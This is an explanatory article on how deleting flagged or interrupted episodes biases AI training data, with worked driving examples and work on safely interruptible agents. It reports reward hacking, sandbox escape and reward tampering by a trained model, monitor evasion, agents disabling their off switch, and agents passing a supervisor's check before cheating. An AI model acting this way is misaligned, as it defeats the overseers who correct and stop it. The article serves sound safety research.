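# Selection bias from discarding flagged or interrupted episodes in AI training data

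## Which episodes are discarded, and why

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ from the cases left out. In AI training, it can come from routine data cleaning. An episode is the recording, from start to end, of one drive, one robot task or one answer by a language model. Developers delete the episodes that a safety system stopped, a human interrupted or a content filter marked as harmful, and train a model on the rest. The mark that identifies an episode for deletion is called a flag, and the episodes that remain are called the retained data.

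Suppose a test car approaches a city junction where a parked van half hides a cyclist. The car holds its speed, so the safety driver brakes and takes control. Some production cars save such moments automatically. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that store the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each intervention. Their driving model revises its plan ten times a second, so one recording holds about 600 time steps. They kept these recordings and learned from them. Another team might delete every recording that contains an intervention because the car behaved badly in it. That team would lose the ordinary approach to the junction, the view of the half-hidden cyclist and the human's braking, along with a few seconds of bad driving. Its remaining recordings of the junction would show only drives on which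 nobody had to step in.

### What a model learns from an episode

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. For a car, the situation is what the sensors register and the action is a planned path. For a language model, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the entire response to a prompt as the action. The probability of that response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word pieces), each given the ones before it. The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the actions in the recorded data. It may be that of a person, a machine or the two in turn.

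Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. *DTCCL* (2025), a paper on self-driving buses, gives the standard form, in which the policy is adjusted to reduce the average squared distance between its actions and the human's across the recorded situations. This average does not measure the consequences of the actions. It also excludes situations missing from the data, so the policy's behaviour there depends on what it extrapolates from other situations.

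In reinforcement learning, a model takes its own actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Developers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, and the model may find ways to score well on it without doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. The most common methods for language models make the actions in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to the attempt's reward minus a baseline, which is often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. If the average is 0.6, the actions in an attempt that earned 0.2 become less likely. If developers leave that attempt out of the update, its actions are not made less likely, and the average used for the other attempts also changes.

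Language models go through these forms of training in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, and continues with reinforcement learning. The reward in reinforcement learning comes from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs, or from a preference model trained on human comparisons to score answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a transfer of familiar tools, with preference scores replacing rewards and rules on harmlessness, honesty and refusal replacing physical safety limits. Developers can filter documents in pre-training, example answers in fine-tuning, and the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning.

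### The three triggers

| Trigger | Who sets the flag | When | What nobody observes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stop | An automatic monitor, or a person with a stop button | Before or during the act | What the act would have led to |
| Human takeover | A driver or operator | During the episode, on a forecast of trouble | How the machine would have finished alone |
| Content flag | A filter or a reviewer | Usually once the text or image is complete | How a reader would have responded |

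Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a safety stop for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. When a classifier detects an attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so the recording contains the attempt but no result. Such flags can also come from outside the training system. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a cloud provider's firewall, not the training curves, first alerted the ROME model's developers to security violations from their own training servers.

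A person who presses an emergency stop gives just as little information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the emergency stop as the simplest form of human supervision, a yes-or-no signal that rules out some behaviour without specifying the task. For example, a craft that is supposed to land can avoid every stop either by landing well or by staying away from the ground.

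A takeover adds a demonstration of what the human did next, but its timing depends on human judgement. In *MILE* (2025), a study of robot supervision, the operator intervenes when they predict a failure, without seeing the robot's next action. That judgement can be wrong. Ren and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes intervene too late or when the car's plan was reasonable. In their logs, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, and 22.3% concerned obstacles.

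A rule that deletes all driver takeovers removes a good deal of unremarkable driving along with the near-collisions. California DMV (2026), the state's motor-vehicle department, publishes yearly reports on disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department supports replacing these reports because companies overreport routine deactivations that have no bearing on safety. Reviewers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) sorted 20-second clips by driving context and found 6,329 clips of plain lane keeping or car following with no visible manoeuvre. The context was not always clear from the recordings, and a blind relabelling of 325 clips matched the first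 labels only 79.4% of the time.

Content filters examine the whole text or image. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known files) among the methods the company may use to find illegal material. The filtered episode is complete, but the data lack what would have happened next. If a filter withholds an answer from a user, the user never replies to it, and there is no record of whether the answer would have done harm or cleared up a misunderstanding.

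### Five things to do with a flagged episode

Whole-episode deletion removes all 600 steps of the junction recording, including the half minute before anyone touched the brake. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is screening, which keeps the episode out of the update so that it earns neither reward nor penalty. Developers may then sample a replacement. *EmbodyAgent* (2026), a training pipeline for agents that act by writing Python code, rejects failed runs longer than one million tokens, mainly because they fill the computer's memory. It samples up to three replacements for each group of attempts.

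Truncation keeps the episode up to the flag and cuts the rest. For the test car, about 300 steps would remain. If the flag comes late, the retained part ends with the car holding its speed as it approaches the cyclist, and an imitation learner will copy this like any other driving. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) place the cut later, ending each robot episode as soon as the human has finished correcting the machine, so that the correction is kept.

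Masking keeps the whole recording but excludes chosen steps from what the model must learn to produce. The team could mask the two seconds in which the car should have slowed and still train on the other 58. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots store each successful run in full and label every frame to show whether a human or the machine was in control. The corrective training uses only segments from human takeovers as actions to copy. Masking can also exclude faults inside episodes that no outcome filter would flag. *ROSS* (2026) masks parts of successful runs by language models. Mistakes that the model then visibly corrected made up about 70% of the masked content in mathematics, while redundant exploration was the largest category in programming.

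A penalty keeps the flagged episode in the update but lowers its reward, which is possible only if the episode has a reward to lower. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models (2026)* describes a grader that flags circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 if the model never reaches the exact answer. The final reward cannot fall below zero, so a looping attempt that had earned 0.1 loses only 0.1.

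Relabelling keeps the recorded situation but changes the response the model learns from it. Ren and colleagues replace the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover when an alternative path scores clearly higher. *StepGuard* (2026) does something similar for agents. It preserves the steps before the unsafe one and has a language model write a new continuation, either a refusal or a safe way to keep serving the user. Relabelling requires a source for the new label. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also collects the second before each takeover, but no expert was driving then, so those frames have a verbal description and no action to copy.

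Working pipelines mix these treatments. Besides rejecting oversized runs, *EmbodyAgent* ends an episode once four blocks of code have failed and penalises each error.

### Why developers delete

Some material should not be in a training set. OpenAI filters its data for safety, tries to remove content that is illegal under European Union law and reduces the amount of personal information. Privacy is a greater concern with recordings of agents because, as *Distill Until Divergence* (2026) acknowledges, they can contain user requests and retrieved documents.

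Researchers also discard broken recordings. Ren and colleagues discarded samples with missing sensor data or a discontinuous path, which left 11,162 takeover segments. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from human takeovers of simulated robots, excludes runs in which the simulated physics failed, and it also excludes near-misses. The researchers kept records of the discarded attempts, with separate counts for those that ended in an operator stop, a time limit or a physics fault, so the number left out is known.

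Technical cleaning can still unintentionally remove some kinds of situations more than others. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator study, cut recordings into five-frame windows and kept only those in which at least 60% of the frames had the same steering direction. This removed ambiguous windows, including some from moments when a car enters a turn. The training set already had few critical moments, with braking in only 2.0% of its windows. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) keeps the frames before a collision only if the camera shows the other party. A camera-based model could learn little from the discarded frames, but removing them leaves only collisions that give visible warning.

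When a human takes control to rescue a robot halfway through a task, the later steps start from situations that neither would have reached alone. Hu and colleagues end their episodes early to avoid collecting these steps. *Learning from Fleet Experience* filters the frames around the handover to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements.

Developers also fear that a model will learn the unwanted act. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated infrastructure and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before that training. The company had earlier rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs of reward hacking. Both cases concern misconduct that earned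 a reward, so they are strong evidence against rewarding flagged episodes but weaker evidence for deleting them, since a penalty also withholds the reward. However, penalizing flagged episodes may teach the model to evade the monitor, a risk Anthropic tried to avoid when it adapted its classifier for training.

Deleting episodes for a good reason can still leave unrepresentative data. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work in a computer's command line, notes that failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs show recovery more directly than the final successful commands, and that filtering for success can remove these steps.

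### Wald and the aircraft that returned

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from only those that passed a selection. The usual illustration is the mathematician Abraham Wald's work at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to armour bombers on the fuselage, where returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. The surviving sources are a set of technical memoranda, two vague passages in a colleague's memoir, and that colleague's later remark that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman adds that Wald gave no advice on what to do, though the last memorandum mentions that its results could guide where to place armour.

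The memoranda date from 1943 and appeared in print as Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. One hypothetical example has 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a hit, the same for every hit. Of the planes hit twice, a share q² comes home, so the number that return with two hits, divided by q², gives the number originally hit twice. The same step works for each number of hits. If only hits bring planes down, these reconstructed groups must add up to all the planes that did not return unhit, which are 40% of the total:

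0.17/q + 0.0725/q² + 0.03/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.40

The solution is q ≈ 0.85. Wald then calculates the risk of a hit to each part of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area and should receive that share of the hits, but they account for only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61, and the chance of loss is 39%. The fuselage has 34.6% of the area and the largest share of the observed hits, 38.6%. The same calculation gives a 5% chance of loss, so the fuselage is among the safest places to be hit.

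Wald could not derive this result from the returning planes alone. He shows that their damage is not enough to determine both where hits fall and how deadly they are. If the returning planes were hit in only one of two areas, the other area may never have been hit, or every plane hit there may have been lost. He therefore took the distribution of hits from the spread of the guns or from trials with dummy bullets. He also knew how many planes had set out.

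An episode that ends without a flag is like a bomber that returned. The analogy is imperfect, since a flag can be a false alarm and a flagged recording, unlike a lost bomber, is still available until someone deletes it. But the retained data are ambiguous in the same way as the returning planes, because a junction that looks quiet may be safe or may be one where every dangerous drive ended in a takeover.

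## How deletion changes the situations, actions and outcomes in the data

The effect of deletion is easier to see by starting with a complete set of drives and removing the flagged ones than by reasoning backwards from what remains, as Wald did with the planes that returned. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drives through a junction, the car meets dense traffic on 200. It pushes into a gap on 100 of those and waits on the other 100. Safety stops end 40 of the drives where it pushes in, 2 of those where it waits, and 8 of the 800 drives in light traffic. All the other drives end well. The developers then delete every stopped drive in full.

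| Situation and action | Drives | Stopped | Retained | Keep probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 800 | 8 | 792 | 0.99 |
| Dense traffic, car waits | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0.98 |
| Dense traffic, car pushes in | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| All drives | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0.95 |

The keep probability is the chance that an episode ends without a flag, given what has happened so far. Let k(s) be this probability when the episode has reached situation s, and k(s,a) the probability after the system takes action a there. In dense traffic the car pushes in half the time, so k(dense) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79. The formulas below assume that a flag ends the episode and that the description of a situation includes everything that affects what happens next.

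### Difficult situations become rarer

Bayes' rule gives the share of each situation in the retained data. If P(s) is the original share of situation s at some step, and K is the share of all episodes that the developers keep, then:

P(s | kept) = P(s) × k(s) / K

Deletion multiplies each situation's share of the data by its chance of a clean ending, divided by K, the fraction of all episodes kept. Dense traffic therefore falls from 20% of the data to 0.20 × 0.79/0.95 = 16.6%, and light traffic rises from 80% to 83.4%.

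Because k(s) depends on the whole rest of the episode, deletion also removes data recorded long before anything goes wrong. If one approach road always leads into dense traffic, its keep probability is also 0.79, and deletion removes quiet recordings of that road at the same rate as recordings of the crowded junction.

When the training average includes fewer drives in dense traffic, an imitator's errors there count for less. Similarly, when developers keep only successful runs, the failed installations that *Terminal Agents* describes become rarer in the data.

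### Risky actions become less common

Within a situation, deletion also changes the mix of actions. Let b(a|s) be the share of action a under the behaviour policy. Its share in the retained data is:

P(a | s, kept) = b(a|s) × k(s,a) / k(s)

Deletion raises an action's share of the cases in a situation if its keep probability is above the average there, and lowers that share if its keep probability is below the average. For pushing in, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.60/0.79 = 0.38, so pushing falls from 50% to 38% of the dense cases and waiting rises to 62%.

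*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the policy that results from copying this mix. The method is widely used under other names, for example when developers sample many answers from a language model and fine-tune it on the ones that pass a check. Russo proves that a policy that exactly copies the actions in successful episodes never has a lower success rate than the policy that produced them. If success means finishing without a stop, a car that pushes in on 38% of its dense drives will be stopped on 16.4% of them, compared with 21% before. Over 1,000 drives in the original traffic, stops fall from 50 to about 41.

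In each situation, the average benefit of switching to the copied mix of actions, relative to the original success rate, exactly equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. In dense traffic the standard deviation is 0.19 and the mean is 0.79, so the keep probability rises by 5.8%, from 0.790 to 0.836. This closes only a quarter of the gap to a car that always waits. Copying achieves almost nothing when the actions' success rates are close. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and copying the successes raises the overall rate by 0.005 percentage points, which is 1% of the possible gain.

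This caution depends on the number of flags, not the severity of the harm, because a stop that prevented a scrape and a stop that prevented a death each remove one episode. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how much ignoring severity can matter in a small gambling problem. The recorded agent chooses equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. However much data it has, an imitator trained only on the episodes that paid 1 will take this gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, when it could have had a certain 1.

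The imitator can also become bolder if developers do more than discard flagged drives. Suppose they keep only the unstopped drives on which the car crossed the junction quickly. The 60 dense drives that remain are then all pushes, so an imitator will push in every time. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related failure in Decision Transformer, a model that chooses actions to match a requested score. In driving, requesting a high score can produce overly aggressive behaviour, because the model does not account for events outside its control that helped earlier drives reach that score. Similarly, in Russo's simulated choice among 100 actions, keeping only fairly high-scoring attempts improved the average result, but a very high threshold favoured volatile actions with poor averages.

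### Outcomes look safer than they were

The third change affects what appears to follow from an action. If P(s'|s,a) is the true chance that situation s' comes next, its chance in the retained data is:

P(s' | s, a, kept) = P(s'|s,a) × k(s') / k(s,a)

Episodes that end in a stop have a keep probability of zero, so the probabilities of the remaining outcomes rise to sum to 1. The true chance that a push ends well is 0.60, but in the retained data it is 0.60 × 1/0.60 = 1, so pushing in appears to carry no risk.

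Deletion also changes how often events before the stop appear in the data, by the same formula. Suppose that, one second after the test car's decision, the nearest other car is slowing down on half of the dense drives and holding its speed on the other half. The other driver is reacting to a queue ahead, so the split is the same whether the test car pushes or waits. All 40 stopped pushes come from the 50 pushes on which the other car held its speed. Those pushes have a keep probability of 10/50, or 0.2, so their share of all pushes in the data falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or 17%. In the remaining data, the other car slows down after 83% of pushes.

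Mathematicians know this formula as Doob's h-transform. *The Doob-h transform*, a teaching page from Rutgers University, gives it for a random walk that must reach a target before it hits a wall. The formula multiplies the probability of each step by the chance of success from the new position and divides it by the chance of success from the old one. *Conservation laws and effective hadronization models* (2026), a physics paper, uses the same calculation instead of running simulations and discarding those that miss a required end state. The reweighting adds a drift towards regions where success is likely. The retained driving data contain a similar drift, in which other cars seem to make room for a car that pushes in.

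Russo calls the favourable events in successful episodes "lucky draws", because an imitator can copy the actions in those episodes but not the luck. In the example, 1.1% of all retained drives contain a push in front of a car that keeps its speed. An imitator in the original traffic would meet that situation on 3.8% of its drives, more than three times as often as in its training data. Russo shows that an imperfect imitator can lose more performance when this mismatch is large.

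Text generation is an exception. When a language model adds a token, the next situation is always the old text plus that token, so deletion cannot favor lucky outcomes. For any one prompt, deletion changes how often each token is chosen in the data, but not the transitions. It can also change the mix of prompts, since episodes from some prompts are more likely to be kept. Once the model calls tools or talks to a user, it receives results that it does not control, and deletion can again bias the transitions.

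### Why an imitator becomes cautious and a planner becomes bold

An imitator learns how often each action is taken in each situation. A planner compares the predicted results of several actions and chooses the best, often using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will happen after a given action. Suppose pushing in saves ten seconds and the developers count a safety stop as a loss of 60 seconds. In the full record, pushing in raises the chance of a stop from 2% to 40%. This adds an expected loss of 0.38 × 60, or about 23 seconds, so the car should wait. In the retained data, neither action ever leads to a stop, so pushing in appears to save ten seconds at no added risk, and the planner will choose it every time.

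Over 1,000 drives in the original traffic, that planner would have 88 stops, with 80 in dense traffic and 8 in light traffic. The original policy had 50, and the imitator would have about 41. A planner using the true risks would always wait and would have 12.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same problem in a more general framework. It labels each step "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, then works out how episodes are distributed if every step is optimal. Deletion is the special case in which an ordinary step has a reward of zero and a flagged step has a reward of minus infinity. Levine shows that requiring every step to be optimal changes the distributions of starting situations, actions and transitions. An agent that plans with the changed transitions is risk-seeking, because it acts as though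 it could prevent the rare but very bad results of a dangerous action. Levine's remedy is to keep the starting situations and transitions at their true probabilities and let only the policy change. This requires the true transition probabilities, which the retained data no longer contain.

A reinforcement learner that estimates the value of its actions only from retained episodes can come to prefer a route on which people interrupt it more often. The same bias can occur when nobody deletes anything on purpose. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so the standard datasets contain few risky moments that end badly.

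### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason it is missing. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) explains the classes with a survey of cannabis use among adolescents. Answers are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the participants, such as when a printing error leaves out the question. The observed and missing answers then don't differ systematically. Similarly, a disk fault might erase 50 of the 1,000 drives regardless of their content. Apart from chance variation, dense traffic would still make up 20% of the remaining drives, and the car would still push in on half of the dense drives.

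Data are called "missing at random", a confusing name, if the observed data can explain every systematic difference between the missing and recorded data. For example, cannabis users might answer a survey less often only because more of them come from poorer families, and the survey has recorded family circumstances. For the drives, suppose a log lists the traffic and the car's action on all 1,000, and a storage rule erases the recordings of 40 of the 100 pushes, chosen at random. Pushes are now underrepresented in the recordings, but the log can be used to account for the difference. The 60 that remain are a fair sample of the 100, and about 24 of them should contain a safety stop.

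In the remaining class, missing not at random, some of the difference between missing and observed cases has a cause that the observed data do not cover. For example, adolescents who use cannabis might skip a question about it for fear that their parents will find out. Deleting the drives that ended in a safety stop falls in this class. It also removes 40 pushes, but the other car kept its speed in all 40 of them and in only 10 of the 60 that remain. A log of traffic and actions cannot explain that difference. The log would still show the stop rate, because every missing drive ended in a stop, but it could not replace the recordings of how each danger developed.

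An analyst can often rule out the first class, missing completely at random. In the example, 84% of the deleted drives (42 of 50) were in dense traffic, compared with 16.6% of the retained ones. But Hughes and colleagues note that the observed data alone can never distinguish missing at random from missing not at random. An analyst also has to know how the data went missing. AI developers often know more about this than epidemiologists do, since they may have written the deletion rule themselves. Their advantage is smaller for human takeovers, because these depend on the driver's judgement and the sensors do not record everything the driver noticed.

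### Selection on a common effect

Deletion can also create a relationship between two things that were unrelated. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads. The bell is a collider, a variable that two others influence, and the false relationship that comes from selecting on it is called collider bias.

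A safety stop in dense traffic is a collider too. It becomes more likely if the test car pushes in and the other car keeps its speed. Before deletion these two events were unrelated, because the other car slowed on half the drives whatever the test car did. Suppose the two stopped waits were one of each kind. The retained dense drives then divide as follows:

| | Other car slows | Other car keeps its speed |
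|---|---|---|
| Test car pushes in | 50 | 10 |
| Test car waits | 49 | 49 |

In these drives, the other car keeps its speed one time in six after a push and half the time after a wait. A model trained on them could conclude that pushing in makes other drivers slow down.

*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the size of this distortion. The size depends on whether the two causes interact, meaning that one changes the other's effect on the keep probability. After a push, the keep probability is 1 if the other car slows and 0.2 if it does not. After a wait, it is 0.98 in both cases. The odds ratio in the retained data is therefore the original odds ratio multiplied by (0.2 × 0.98)/(1 × 0.98), which is 0.2. If a car that kept its speed had reduced the keep probability by the same factor after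 a push and after a wait, this multiplier would be 1 and no false relationship would appear, but the retained data would still contain too few cars that kept their speed.

Selection bias can appear in real data. Munafò and colleagues looked at a British birth cohort and found no association between a genetic score for smoking and whether a mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). They then repeated the analysis in a sub-study of families who had given DNA samples at several ages. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be in this group, and smokers were less likely. The odds ratio in the sub-study was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). This single result is modest evidence because the interval barely excludes 1, but their simulations also showed bias from selection. The confidence interval included the true value of zero in 97 of 100 simulated studies with weak selection, but in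 only 45 of 100 with stronger selection.

Selection by safety stops can be much stronger than the participation effects in those simulations. In the example, the odds of staying in the data are 49 to 1 for a wait and 1.5 to 1 for a push.

### When deletion is harmless

Deletion leaves the mix of situations, actions or outcomes unchanged if the keep probabilities in the corresponding formula cancel. The mix of situations stays the same if k(s) equals K everywhere, as with the disk fault. The shares of actions stay the same if k(s,a) equals k(s) for every action the recorded policy takes, as would happen if developers deleted all drives from one rainy week, whatever the car did in them. They also stay the same if the recorded policy always takes the same action in a given situation, because that action's share is 100% with or without deletion. The apparent results of an action stay the same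 if every situation that can follow it has the same keep probability.

Whether deletion is harmful therefore depends on what the model has to learn. Hughes and colleagues state that, for most regression models, analyzing only the complete cases gives unbiased results if the chance of a case being complete does not depend on the outcome after accounting for the other variables. For an imitator, the outcome is the action and the other variables describe the situation. For a world model, the outcome is the next situation, and the action is one of the other variables. The storage rule that randomly erases 40 pushes therefore makes an imitator learn the wrong frequency of pushes, but a world model can still learn correctly what happens after a push.

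Paster and colleagues prove a similar condition for models that learn to reach a goal by copying the episodes that reached it. Such a model can reach the goal reliably only if selecting those episodes does not change how likely the environment's random events appear to be. The flag in the example violates this condition because it depends on the other car's speed. A flag that depended only on the test car's own action at the junction would satisfy it.

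The condition is harder to meet in longer episodes. The lottery over pushes does not affect predictions about what follows a push, but it does affect predictions about the road before the junction. Drives that reach dense traffic are less likely to be kept than other drives, so a route that leads there will seem to do so less often than it does. Any selection at a late step is also selection on the outcome of earlier steps.

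Deletion reduces the amount of data even when it leaves the proportions correct. If a situation or action has zero probability of being kept, no examples of it remain to learn from, and reweighting the retained episodes cannot restore it.

### Deletion compared with truncation

Suppose the developers instead truncate each of the 50 stopped drives just before the stop, after the recording has captured the test car's action and the other car's response.

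| | All 1,000 drives | After deletion | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with some recording left | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share in dense traffic | 20% | 16.6% | 20% |
| Pushing in, as a share of dense drives | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Other car keeps its speed after a push | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Pushes with a recorded stop | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Truncation restores the correct shares of situations and actions, as well as the first part of each outcome. The remaining error is in the last step before the flag. The other car kept its speed on 50 pushes. Of those recordings, 40 break off and the other 10 continue to a good ending. A world model that learns only from recorded next steps will predict that this situation always ends well.

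In general, truncation leaves out only what the flag removes at the next step. If f is the chance that a flag immediately follows action a in situation s, each unflagged next situation s' appears with probability P(s'|s,a)/(1 − f). With deletion, the distortion at every step depends on the chance of a flag anywhere in the rest of the episode, and the difference between the two methods grows with episode length. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flag, 45% of 600-step episodes would contain one. Deletion would discard all of those episodes, including the many ordinary steps that truncation would keep.

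Developers can reduce the remaining error by marking each cut that was followed by a safety stop. A world model could then learn that 40 of the 50 pushes in front of a car that kept its speed ended in a stop. Without the marker, the cut looks like any other end of a recording. The marker makes no difference to an imitator that copies every recorded action. It learns from the 40 stopped pushes along with the other 60, and will push in on half of its dense drives, as the original car did.

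## Why danger looks harmless to a model trained on what is left

Deleting interrupted episodes can look like a safety measure as well as a way of cleaning data. If a system never learns from the moments when a human stopped it, it should have no reason to resist being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defined this aim as safe interruptibility for agents that learn by reinforcement. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

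In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. The average trip is worth 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers set the rewards to send it out. If the designers delete the interrupted trips, every remaining trip earns 1 and the robot goes outside again.

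Deletion works here because the rain doesn't affect what an uninterrupted trip would earn. But Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias. They link to a counterexample in which the human interrupts only after the agent has had bad luck.

### A counterexample to deletion

Reinforcement learners often compare actions by their value, which is the total reward expected to follow. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. In the counterexample, action b leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later, so its value is γ/2. Action a leads to a random fork with an average reward of 1/3, so its value is γ/3, and the agent should choose b.

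For example, action a has an average reward of 1/3 if it leads with equal odds to a branch with a reward of 2/3 or a branch with no reward. Suppose a human interrupts the agent every time it enters the branch with no reward, and the developers delete those episodes. In the retained data, action a always gives a reward of 2/3.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True value | γ/3 | γ/2 |
| Value in the retained data | 2γ/3 | γ/2 |
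| Chance of an interruption | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent now chooses *a*, which earns a third less than *b* and raises the chance of an interruption from zero to one half. Collecting more data does not help, because the developers delete every new episode that could correct the estimate.

The agent can still make the wrong choice even if the human misses some cases. If the human interrupts a share p of the visits to the empty branch, the average reward after action a in the retained data is (2/3)/(2 − p). When p is greater than 2/3, this average is above 1/2 and the agent wrongly chooses a. At p = 0.5, the agent overestimates the reward for a as 0.44 instead of 0.33, but it makes the right choice.

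The planner at the junction made the same mistake by using a world model to predict the results of pushing in. The agent in the counterexample has no world model and only needs to average the rewards recorded after each action. Reweighting the remaining episodes may not correct the mistake. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that a reweighting algorithm can fail to find the correct values even if every possible episode recurs infinitely often.

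### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong leave the interrupted episodes in the data. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. In situation s, the probability that the agent takes a given action is:

θ × I(s) × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

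A built-in rule sets I(s), a number from 0 to 1, to determine whether to interrupt the agent in situation s, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal. θ limits how often the agent obeys that rule. Both are part of the agent, not its environment, so neither is the probability that a human presses the button. The interruption policy might make a robot step back from a cliff or stand still. The record then contains the forced action as though the agent had chosen it, and the effect on learning depends on the update rule.

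Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules for estimating the value of each action in each situation. Both adjust the estimate after every step. Q-learning moves it towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the value of the best action available next. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action actually taken next. If a human forces a poor action, its low value pulls down Sarsa's estimate for the previous action, while Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action.

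Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a problem that has two situations and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first situation, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. There it earns 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first situation, where nobody interrupts it. Replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy is a small change that makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

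The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. If a human always stopped the agent in some situation, it would never learn what its other actions there lead to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ, the probability that an attempted interruption succeeds, below 1 and raise it slowly. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, about 7% of attempted interruptions would still fail after a million steps. According to a later paper on multi-agent systems, such slow schedules guard against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and faster ones may be enough in practice.

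These guarantees do not hold if someone has deleted whole episodes from the data. Q-learning weights each next situation by how often it appears in the data, so training on the retained episodes in the counterexample would also give a value of 2γ/3 for action a.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy selected. In one test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. A flaw in the reward gives the agent 3 instead of 2 for cheating in the real task, and 1 instead of 0 for cheating in the simulation. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The paper also used two small grid tasks. In one,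 the agent could disable its own off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

| Learning method | Task with a supervisor | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters the real task, tries to cheat, gets stopped | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own choice of next action | Same as Q-learning | No | Yes |
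| Sarsa, updated with the executed action | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats in the real task | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try out variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In the supervisor task, they produced an agent that passed the check and then cheated. All 100 training runs of each method ended with the behaviour in the table. The grid tasks had 15 runs. The version of Sarsa that ignores interruptions was unstable late in training on the off-switch task.

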